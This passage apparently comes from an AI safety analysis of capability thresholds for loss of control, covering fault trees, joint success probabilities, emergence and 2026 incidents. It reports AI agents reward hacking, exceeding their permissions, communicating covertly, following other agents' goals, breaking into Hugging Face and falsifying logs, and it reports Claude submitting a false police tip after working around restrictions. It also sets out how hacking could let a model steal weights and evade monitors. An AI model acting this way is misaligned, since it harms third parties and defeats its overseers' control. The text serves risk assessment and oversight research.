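The other condition, replacing all the research staff, seems further off. The Mythos 5.2 system card says the model does not seem close to meeting it. Scores on an Anthropic test of how well models can substitute for its researchers have moved unevenly. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model. These percentages are test scores, not shares of the researchers' jobs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,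 2026) adds that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains.

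Both statements can be true if AI does a growing share of the research while other sources of progress run out. The company would then owe its gains to AI but progress no faster than before. It would not meet Anthropic's or OpenAI's condition about pace, yet its people might understand less and less of the work. The pace of progress is therefore a poor guide to how much control people still have over the research.

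### Whether either ability is enough

According to the argument that hacking is enough, this one ability helps a model overcome several separate obstacles to replication and stealth. A model without access to its weights can steal them, and a model without money or processors can break into machines that have them. If people are watching, it can try to alter the logs and monitoring tools they rely on.

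This argument should change how developers read their other test results. Suppose a company argues that its model cannot escape because it cannot reach its weights, and that it cannot commit sabotage unnoticed because it cannot change the logs. Both inability arguments depend on the company's computer security keeping the model out. If the model reaches Critical for hacking, the company has to re-examine the two arguments together, even if the model's replication and stealth scores have not changed.

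But hacking does not supply a reason to escape. A model that is very good at hacking but respects its instructions is no closer to escaping than a weak hacker, unless somebody directs it to escape. Hacking also helps only where computer security is the barrier. Even a model with administrative control of a network may be unable to stop a company from disconnecting machines, restoring systems from offline backups or cutting the power. The first break-in also has to go unnoticed for long enough to make later ones possible. The test on Zero Energy had no defenders, which removed this difficulty. Hacking could plausibly be enough for a model that is already inclined to escape and that nobody is watching closely, but those are two large additional conditions.

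AI research is different because it can affect every other ability. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues from METR's assessment that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He adds that METR found no clear bottleneck. He expects recursive self-improvement to go very badly, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

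One reply is that research takes time and computing power, and the company controls both. A model cannot easily carry out a large training run in secret. The improved abilities go to a successor, which may not share the earlier model's aims, and the company can test the successor before using it. AI research is therefore a slower and more visible way to gain other abilities than hacking.

The reply weakens as progress speeds up. Suppose a developer sets an alert threshold six months of normal progress below a dangerous level. At double the pace it has three months to respond, and at OpenAI's fivefold pace it has a little over five weeks. Arguments that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities also go out of date sooner. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case against sabotage risk with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists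 as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Faster research brings more such changes in a given period and leaves less time to examine each one. If AI systems also do much of the safety testing, a flaw in one generation could go unnoticed in the next.

The objection about disposition is weaker here too. A model has to be misaligned or under malicious direction before it uses hacking to escape, but AI research can get out of control without such a model, because the company wants faster research and will assign the work itself. Anthropic warns in its filing that it may lose visibility into some processes, in ways that could become difficult for any group of humans "to understand and control". Helpful, obedient models could bring about this passive loss of control.

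Even so, people would have to keep handing over the work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to improve models' capabilities more slowly, while METR was still studying how fast Anthropic itself was moving. The company could have slowed its own research at any point in those weeks. Testing a model cannot show whether a company would slow down while its competitors carried on, because that depends on the company and its rivals.

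## How capabilities combine: the logic and the arithmetic

Whether hacking or AI research alone is enough for loss of control depends on how abilities combine, as do most other arguments about a model's safety. Suppose a developer decides that a model good at hacking is safe to release because it is bad at hiding. This assumes that the harm requires both abilities. If it requires only hacking, or if a good enough hacker hardly needs to hide, the release is a mistake even if every test score is correct.

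### How one ability affects another

In the simplest case, a harm requires several abilities together, which engineers call an AND condition. To run outside its developer's control, for example, a model must both obtain its own weights and keep a copy running somewhere. In an OR condition, any one of several abilities is enough. The copy needs a computer, which the model could get by earning money to rent one or by breaking into one.

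One low score is therefore enough for an inability argument under an AND condition, but hardly reassuring under an OR condition.

One ability can also replace another. For example, a model that can hack could run a copy of itself on a stolen machine instead of paying for one. The copy still needs a machine, but the model can get it with either money or hacking, so this is an OR condition inside an AND condition. A developer that tested only whether its model could earn money, and concluded from a low score that the model could not get machines for its copies, would have overlooked hacking.

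Finally, one ability can strengthen another, so that the model needs less of the second. For example, a model that hacks quickly can manage with mediocre stealth, though it still needs some. AND and OR cannot express this because they treat an ability as something a model either has or lacks.

### A small fault tree

Engineers who assess aircraft and nuclear plants often draw a fault tree. They start with the failure they want to prevent and work backwards, asking at each point what would have to be true, until they reach conditions that they can check. A deliberately small tree for active loss of control could start with a model doing serious harm that people cannot stop in time. All of these conditions would have to hold:

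- The model has a propensity to do the harm, or somebody directs it to.
- It is stealthy enough that nobody stops it early.
- It is in a position to do the harm, either inside the company or outside.
  - Inside, it can alter important systems, because people have given it access or because it can hack its way in.
  - Outside, it can run copies of itself. This takes skill at replication and also a copy of its weights, which it can get if they are public or if it can steal them by hacking.

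In symbols, with × for AND and + for OR, the failure requires

propensity × stealth × (access + hacking + replication × public weights)

Multiplying this out gives the tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of conditions that are enough to bring about the failure. There are three:

1. propensity, stealth and access
2. propensity, stealth and hacking
3. propensity, stealth, replication and public weights

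A model with the propensity, stealth, replication and hacking could also cause the failure by stealing its weights and leaving. That combination is not minimal, because in this tree a model with only the propensity, stealth and hacking can do the harm from inside the company.

None of the cut sets consists of one capability, but a single capability is enough when everything else in one of its sets is already in place. The first set contains stealth, propensity and access, of which only stealth is a capability. A cautious developer will often assume the propensity and may have granted the access itself, which leaves stealth as the only missing condition. A cut set can also be completed without any change in the model, for example if a company publishes the weights of a model that is inclined to do harm and already good at hiding and replicating.

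An inability argument has to show that the model lacks at least one item in every set. Showing that it lacks stealth would be enough, because all three sets include stealth. Showing that it cannot replicate would rule out only the third set. A developer that concedes both propensity and stealth has to show that the model has no access, that it cannot hack, and that it either cannot replicate or cannot get its weights from a public source.

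The argument also depends on having found every route, as Google's list of critical levels does. If the model could talk an employee into giving it access, propensity, stealth and persuasion would form a fourth set.

### Joint chances

As an illustration, suppose a harm requires four abilities and a hypothetical model succeeds at each of them half the time. If the successes are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the others, the chance of succeeding at all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If the model succeeds at each 80% of the time, the chance is about 41%.

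The successes may well not be independent. Perhaps success depends entirely on whether the model understands the network it is on, so that it succeeds at all four tasks on half of the networks and at none on the rest. Separate tests would still give four scores of 50%, but the chance of succeeding at all four tasks would be 50% instead of 6%. If the four scores were 80% and the successes were still fully correlated, that chance would be 80%.

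The chance that all the abilities work together can never be higher than the lowest score, because the model cannot succeed at everything more often than it succeeds at the hardest part. It can be lower than it would be if the abilities failed independently, because the failures may tend to fall on different occasions. With four scores of 80%, each ability fails on 20% of occasions, so at least one fails on at most 80% of occasions and all four work on at least 20%. The joint chance can therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Testing each ability separately more times would not narrow this range.

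Suppose a harm requires four abilities, and a developer flags any model that scores above 90% on at least one of them. A model that scores 80% on all four isn't flagged, although its chance of succeeding at all of them is 41% if the successes are independent. A model that scores 95% on one and 10% on the other three is flagged, although its chance is only about 0.1% under the same assumption. The rule therefore misses the model that is more than 400 times as likely to succeed.

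The rule makes more sense if any one of the abilities is enough, because the flagged model could then succeed at least 95% of the time. It also makes more sense if the strong ability can replace weak ones. Suppose the 95% is for hacking, and hacking can do the work of two of the other three abilities equally well. The joint chance is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1, or about 9%, roughly 90 times what it would be without substitution. A developer therefore needs to know what an ability can replace to judge whether a single high score is alarming.

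Different routes to a harm also tend to share conditions. Suppose a model with the propensity to do harm has a 50% chance of staying hidden, a 50% chance of hacking its way in and a 50% chance of talking its way in. Each route works only if the model also stays hidden, so each has a 25% chance of success. Treating the routes as independent would give a 44% chance that at least one works. But both fail whenever the model fails to stay hidden, so the correct figure is 0.5 × 0.75, or about 38%.

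### Retries and detection

A model that fails may be able to try again. If each attempt has a 6% chance of success and failures have no consequences, the chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts is about 71%. A low success rate in a test is therefore weak reassurance if the model can keep trying unnoticed.

Detection makes a large difference. Suppose that each failure has a chance *d* of alerting somebody who puts an end to the attempts. If *p* is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance that the model ever succeeds, even with unlimited attempts, is

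*p* / [*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)]

With *p* at 6% and *d* at 50%, this comes to about 12%. The next table repeats this illustration with other values, including those for a model with a 41% chance on each attempt.

| Chance that a failure ends the attempts | Model that succeeds 6% of the time | Model that succeeds 41% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 40% | 87% |
| 50% | 12% | 58% |
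| 90% | 7% | 44% |

Good detection nearly removes the benefit of retrying but doesn't stop a first attempt that works, so it is a much better defence against the weaker model. If a developer's monitoring has caught every attempt so far, that may be because its models' first attempts failed.

Retries also help less than the calculation suggests, because repeated attempts tend to have the same result. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data. When METR ran a model several times on the same task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. In the extreme case, a model with an average success rate of 6% would always succeed on 6% of networks and never on the others, so twenty attempts on one network would be no better than one. Correlation between successes at different abilities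 therefore raises the joint chance of success, but correlation between attempts makes retries less helpful.

### Whether the parts predict the whole

Multiplying the scores assumes that a model does each part as well during a long task as it does in a separate test, but it often does worse. *h1* (2025) reports an experiment with chains of school mathematics problems. The model solved 83% of single problems, so if its errors were independent, it would have solved about 69% of chains of two and 57% of chains of three. It actually solved 35% and 20%.

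Zhao found a related effect within single tasks. In four experiments, two openly available reasoning models could do the first steps of a task, but did those same steps less accurately when asked for twice as many in total. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists that the models had to refer to.

Combining abilities therefore seems to require a separate ability, such as keeping track of earlier results. The smaller models in Anthropic's replication tests had a similar weakness when they had to do the steps in sequence.

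A model may be less dangerous than the product of its scores suggests, but *h1* also found that training on longer chains improved performance on them. A company that trains its next model to do longer tasks, which is what customers want, could make it much better at combining abilities while its scores on the separate parts barely change. A model can also do better than the product of its scores if it notices and corrects its own mistakes. Separate tests of the parts wouldn't reveal either effect, so testers also need to run the whole sequence.

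### Why steady gains can look like a jump

When a harm requires several abilities together, the capability to cause it can seem to appear suddenly even if each ability improves steadily. The next table illustrates this for independent abilities.

| Success rate on each ability | Four abilities together | Ten abilities together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 24% | 3% |
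| 80% | 41% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% |

An evaluator testing all ten abilities together would see almost no successes as the success rate on each ability rises from 50% to 70%. The joint rate climbs from 11% to 90% as the rate on each ability rises from 80% to 99%.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On this definition, nobody could predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from smaller models. That would be a serious problem for capability thresholds, because developers could not count on models approaching the dangerous level gradually.

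A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. They gave models in the GPT-3 family arithmetic problems. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. When they scored the same answers by distance from the correct ones, performance improved smoothly. More test questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. In a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent.

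Schaeffer and colleagues explain this with the arithmetic in the table. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, its chance of getting all *L* digits of an answer right is roughly *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. They acknowledge that the digits are not independent, but the approximation matched the general shape of the results.

The word "mirage" is fair for arithmetic, where a nearly correct answer shows real progress, but it may be falsely reassuring about dangerous tasks. A model that completes three of the four steps of an escape has not escaped, so the all-or-nothing score reflects the harm itself rather than a researcher's choice. By testing the steps separately, developers can detect warning signs that a test of the full task would miss. A model with a true success rate of 1% on the full task would fail all of twenty attempts about 82% of the time, so testers could easily conclude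 that it lacked the ability, even though its scores on the individual steps might already be high.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, tracked how an ability of this kind developed during training. They trained image generators on simple objects that varied in shape, colour and size, then tested them on combinations left out of the training data, such as a small blue triangle. The models learned shape and size fairly early but were slow to learn colour. Once they could change the colour, they quite suddenly became able to draw the small blue triangle. The average of the three separate scores rose smoothly, while their product stayed low and then rose sharply.

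Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula. If a model has a chance *p* of learning each ability in a given period, independently and without forgetting, the chance that it has learned all *n* abilities after *t* periods is

(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* at 10%, the model is more likely than not to have a given ability after 7 periods, every ability in a set of four after 18, and every ability in a set of eight after 24. Doubling the required abilities from four to eight adds only six periods. If real models behaved like this, a long list of requirements would delay the danger much less than it seems to, because the abilities would develop at the same time. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models, and compare their small system to the animals that biologists study before studying humans.

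Later work suggests that the "mirage" explanation is incomplete. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises some continuous scores because a model can improve on them without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also found that, even with continuous scores, performance on some tasks still jumped once the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists other tasks on which progress still looks discontinuous, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols.

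This disagreement affects how much warning a developer can expect. If a jump comes only from multiplying steady gains, a developer can see it coming by measuring the parts. But if some of the parts can themselves jump, even careful measurement of every part could give little notice. The evidence seems to allow for both, so relying only on measurements of the parts for early warning would be unwise.

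*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) extends the same arithmetic to long tasks, assuming that each step succeeds independently and the model never corrects itself. A model that is 99% reliable per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing about 138, so a gain of half a percentage point, which is easy to miss in a test, doubles the length of the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that if the error rate per step falls by a constant percentage each year, the length of task that a model can do grows exponentially.

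Hacking results are at least compatible with this. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the UK institute's hardest simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra got through it in every run that finished. In a chain of thirty independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% increases the chance of completing all of them from 4% to 74%. A change from never succeeding to nearly always succeeding does not have to mean that the model gained a new kind of ability.

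### How closely abilities rise together

Developers want to know whether a model that is strong in one dangerous ability is likely to be strong in the others. The best available evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks. Researchers collect many models' scores on many tests and check whether one hidden quantity, called a common factor, could explain most of the pattern in the scores. Psychologists have long done the same with human intelligence tests.

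Scores on these benchmarks are closely related. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. (A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.) Even benchmarks from different categories had a median correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.79 for those from the same category. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

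Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, since newer models tend to be better at everything. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. The leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and followed the models' release dates fairly closely. After Zhu adjusted for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, though the sample was too small to rule out that the fall was due to chance.

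The common factor may also have weakened as companies began to build models that reason at length before they answer. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the factor's share was 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The second figure is based on only four models, so it is suggestive at best.

All these figures compare one model with another, so they show which capability profiles to expect. A model with four scores of 80% is a more typical product of general training than one with a score of 95% and three of 10%. A rule about single high scores therefore misses what is likely to be the more common profile. The figures do not show whether a single model's successes fall on the same attempts, which the earlier calculation of joint chances needed.

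Correlations between abilities also matter when a developer estimates what an untested model can do. Suppose the developer thinks the model has a 50% chance of having each of four dangerous abilities. If the abilities were independent, the chance that it had all four would be about 6%. If they were correlated about as closely as scores on Epoch AI's benchmarks, the chance would be nearly 30%, assuming that the abilities follow a joint normal distribution. A developer that treats the abilities as independent could therefore seriously underestimate the chance that the model has all four.

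### Whether one general score is enough

If abilities rise together this closely, a list of separate dangerous capabilities may seem redundant. A developer could track one general score and apply strong safeguards to any model above a certain level. This would be cheaper than running dozens of tests and harder to game, since a model would have to underperform on everything to keep its score down. Epoch AI already combines 39 benchmarks into a single index, which matches most models' individual benchmark scores well.

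Models with the same general score can have uneven capability profiles, and that unevenness may make them dangerous. For example, suppose one model scores 30% on each of four abilities, while another scores 90% on one and 10% on the other three. Both average 30%. If a harm requires all four abilities, the even model has about a 0.8% chance of success and the uneven one about 0.09%. If any one ability is enough, the even model has a 76% chance and the uneven one 93%. An index that averages the scores would rate the two models the same, but which is more dangerous depends on whether the harm requires all four abilities or only one.

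Models' capability profiles do differ from the general pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a second dimension in benchmark scores, named after the characteristic strengths and weaknesses of Anthropic's Claude models. Zhu found that several factors predicted a model's score on an unseen benchmark slightly better than a single average did, at least with the best-fitting statistical methods. Earlier studies that Zhu cites found three factors, or eight, partly because they used different rules for counting them. Dangerous abilities can also improve unevenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a large gain on some tests of situational awareness, while its stealth stayed about the same.

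The argument also has a more basic weakness. The common factor comes from tests of skills such as science questions, coding and office work, and nobody has shown that stealth or replication follows it equally closely. The few results on danger and safety show weaker correlations. *FUSE* (2026) ranked twelve models on hazardous knowledge, defences and the severity of their harmful answers. The correlations between the three rankings were only 0.33 to 0.56, and none was statistically significant with so few models. Only hazardous knowledge is strictly a capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their safety, so a general score is almost no guide to propensity.

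A general score is probably most useful for deciding when to test. A large rise should make a developer suspect that several dangerous abilities have improved at once, including ones it has no good test for. But an inability argument depends on the model lacking a particular ability, and an average can hide both a missing ability and an unusually strong one.

### Which bundle matters

Proposals about which abilities matter for loss of control differ in the abilities they list and in how they combine them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses on systems that combine three properties. They are better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion. They can make and carry out plans. And they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

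In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, also sees the main danger in systems that combine three properties: high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would regulate systems with only one or two of these properties more lightly.

Both proposals are short AND conditions made of broad properties, which makes them easy to understand but hard to test. A model that breaks into a hardened network over many hours without help arguably has a good deal of every property on either list. Whether it meets the conditions then depends on how much of each it has, and neither proposal specifies a qualifying test score. Aguirre's own proposed limits apply to computing power.

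Shevlane and colleagues, in a 2023 paper that helped to start the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities, listed nine: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous, even if it lacked some of the nine, if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it was misaligned. In the language of fault trees, the model is dangerous if it completes any one of the cut sets. They added that a model might get people or other AI systems to supply some of the abilities it lacks, so even a complete test of one model could miss abilities that others would supply.

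Uuk and colleagues drew eight properties from threat models and describe them as necessary for loss of control: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in new situations), persuasion, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. Several of these are propensities rather than capabilities. "Necessary" also seems too strong if it means all eight are required together, because a model could sabotage its successor from inside the company without replicating. Uuk and colleagues assess each property separately and list as a limitation that they do not model the properties' joint effect.

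Stix and colleagues looked for a consensus in this literature and found none. They describe disagreement at four levels, starting with which abilities to include. The first *International AI Safety Report* and the EU's Code of Practice both include deception, autonomous replication, AI research and situational awareness. But the Report also lists persuasion, offensive hacking and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think), among others, while the Code adds items that are closer to behaviours, such as seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals.

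Researchers who agree on an ability may still disagree about its parts. For example, some treat self-replication as essential to the danger from models that survive and adapt on their own, and others do not. Researchers also sometimes regroup abilities. Google DeepMind researchers first grouped deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims, with other kinds of deception and persuasion. A year later, they treated it as a separate area.

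Companies don't agree on threshold levels either. When Stix and colleagues compared company thresholds in 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress. Neither company had derived its level from an estimate of loss-of-control risk, and there is no obvious way to convert one company's level into the other's.

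The last disagreement is over how to count combinations. Stix and colleagues observe that thresholds for individual capabilities do not usually reflect the risk from combinations, such as two abilities at different levels. They leave open which combinations are more dangerous than the sum of their parts. OpenAI and Anthropic have since written thresholds with several conditions, but these do not specify how much more of one ability would make up for less of another.

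Some of these disagreements, such as whether a harm requires self-replication, are about the structure of the fault tree and could be settled without probabilities. If a developer published its fault trees, critics could point out missing routes or unnecessary conditions. Agreeing on levels and combinations is harder because it requires evidence about how much of one ability can make up for a lack of another, which tests that measure each ability separately cannot provide.

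## Why ability is not enough: disposition, access and outside defences

Every minimal cut set in the small fault tree includes a propensity to do harm. Two of the three also include a factor that people control, either the access they give a model or the decision to publish its weights. Capability tests measure none of these. In 2026, AI agents at several organisations acted outside their limits on the real internet, which provides some evidence of how ability, disposition and access combine in practice.

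### Apollo's framework

Researchers disagree about which capabilities are critical for loss of control, so Stix and colleagues focus on conditions outside the model that people can already observe and change: its affordances, its permissions and its deployment context (its intended use and the environment it works in). The same model, with the same capability scores, might write marketing copy at one company and help run a power grid at another.

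An organisation using the framework first decides whether the context is a high-stakes one, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. For each affordance, it asks whether the task needs it and what else the model could do with it. It then grants only the permissions the model needs for the task, which security specialists call the principle of least privilege. For example, a coding agent that puts new versions of software online has to upload files and restart a program. If its cloud account can also rent machines and create users, the company should give it a more limited account.

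The Apollo group expects such restrictions to loosen, because companies and governments have economic and strategic reasons to give more capable systems more access. It thinks society will probably reach a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have, or could get, the means to cause a loss of control. That state can last a long time without an accident, because loss of control also needs a trigger, which could be misalignment or some other malfunction.

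Solving alignment would remove only one of these triggers. A system that fully shares its developer's aims could still act on corrupted data. Stix and colleagues therefore think it highly unlikely that society could avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They don't estimate a probability, but to illustrate, a trigger with a 2% chance each year would have about a 64% chance of occurring at least once in 50 years. They recommend preparing for such a threat with emergency plans, tests designed for each deployment, limits on what systems can affect, and strict monitoring.

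The framework is weakest where a model can change its own access. Stix and colleagues anticipate that an advanced system might persuade a poorly informed user to give it more access, or acquire it independently. If a model is good at hacking, a list of its affordances could be out of date within hours of deployment. The advice also conflicts with the incentives the Apollo group describes, since a company that tightly restricts its agents loses some of the work they could do.

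### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which a model has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

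On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts.

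The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They used previously unknown software flaws and login details found on the public internet to take over parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but none of this improved their scores.

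Hacking was the most important ability, but teamwork also mattered. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. A test of one agent working alone would have underestimated what the group could do.

The agents did not need to want to escape for the incident to happen. OpenAI identifies four patterns of misaligned behaviour behind it: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from other agents. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted a "GO" message. A few agents refused to take part, but of the 533 active on the message board as the attack gathered pace, more than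 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task.

Several defences failed before anyone stopped the agents. The server was connected to the internet, and agents used flaws in it to get online. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, and later found that the current version of the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

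OpenAI also missed or did not act on several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led responders to the hacking tests, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them. After the agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling the response did not yet know that agents had been using the server to communicate.

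The agents' disposition also depended on their set-up. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, running its models with ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce their propensity to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that result holds outside the test, the way the company runs a model can greatly change how dangerous it is, and a propensity score from one setting may be a poor guide to another.

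The attack on Hugging Face had mostly died down before OpenAI knew about it. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified, and the break-in had revealed little about the scorer. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, began to stop the remaining tests, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. To cause a lasting loss of control, the agents would have needed computing power independent of OpenAI's test runs, and they would have had to make a sustained effort to hide from people.

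The agents made some progress towards hiding. They falsified records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, though only on a small scale. Their reasoning showed that they meant to fool the scorer, not people. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) argues that the agents could easily have been more secretive if they had focused on human investigators. Cotra wrote in late August that within six months the most capable agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company.

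That forecast is partly about ability, and hacking skills are improving fast enough to make that part plausible. It is harder to predict whether agents would try. Fooling a scorer to pass a test is a much smaller aim than hiding a permanent presence from people. Astra's clean record in OpenAI's later honeypots suggests that agents don't automatically become more inclined to try as they get better at hacking, unless Astra recognised the trap.

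### Claude on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes incidents that required much less ability. During tests and internal work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

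Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, and sending a tip through a website takes little skill. A capability threshold low enough to cover that ability would apply to almost every useful model. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which removed the means to send a tip without changing the model.

| | OpenAI's agents in July | Claude, as reported in October |
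|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Expert hacking and teamwork | Use of websites |
| Dispositions | Cheating, persistence and adopting other agents' goals | Working around restrictions instead of stopping |
| Access | An internal server with an internet connection, from which the agents obtained the rest | The live internet |
| Failed defences | The sandbox, gaps in monitoring, and people's response to warnings | Restrictions on the model's actions, and slow detection in the police case |
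| Missing for a lasting loss of control | Independent computing power and sustained concealment from people | A way to keep operating outside Anthropic's control |
| How it ended | Many runs ended, and OpenAI stopped others after an alert | Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations |

Tests at the UK AI Security Institute show that serious misbehaviour need not involve a break-out either. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. None of the agents had to escape the sandbox. Bhushan attributes the actions to agents being able to do more than their operators meant to authorise, which in Apollo's terms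 means that their affordances exceeded their permissions.

### Whether OpenAI had already crossed its Critical threshold

The July incident also raised the question of whether OpenAI should already have halted development under its own Critical threshold for hacking. Nolan (2026) reported on 25 July that several outside experts thought the models had reached that threshold (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*).

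Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the internal model very much appeared to meet the criteria for Critical. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading of the threshold supported this, since the models had worked independently and combined several previously unknown flaws. But Johnson also said the threshold was ambiguous, because one route to Critical requires a model to find flaws of all severity levels, which might include more serious ones than the agents had used. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

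OpenAI did not directly answer Nolan's questions about this, but its later statements imply that it disagreed. IT Brief New Zealand quotes the company as saying that it had rated earlier models, including Sol, High. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, had played no part in the breach. The internal research model that drove most of the attack therefore does not seem to have been rated Critical.

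Much depends on whether the threshold applies to one agent or to many working together. OpenAI could argue that hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face by sharing discoveries, and that a single agent might have failed. For loss of control, it makes more sense to count what many copies can do together, because a developer may run thousands at once. The other route to Critical requires a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. The critics' case is stronger here because nobody had asked these agents to attack Hugging Face, but the framework also leaves open whether Hugging Face's systems counted as hardened.

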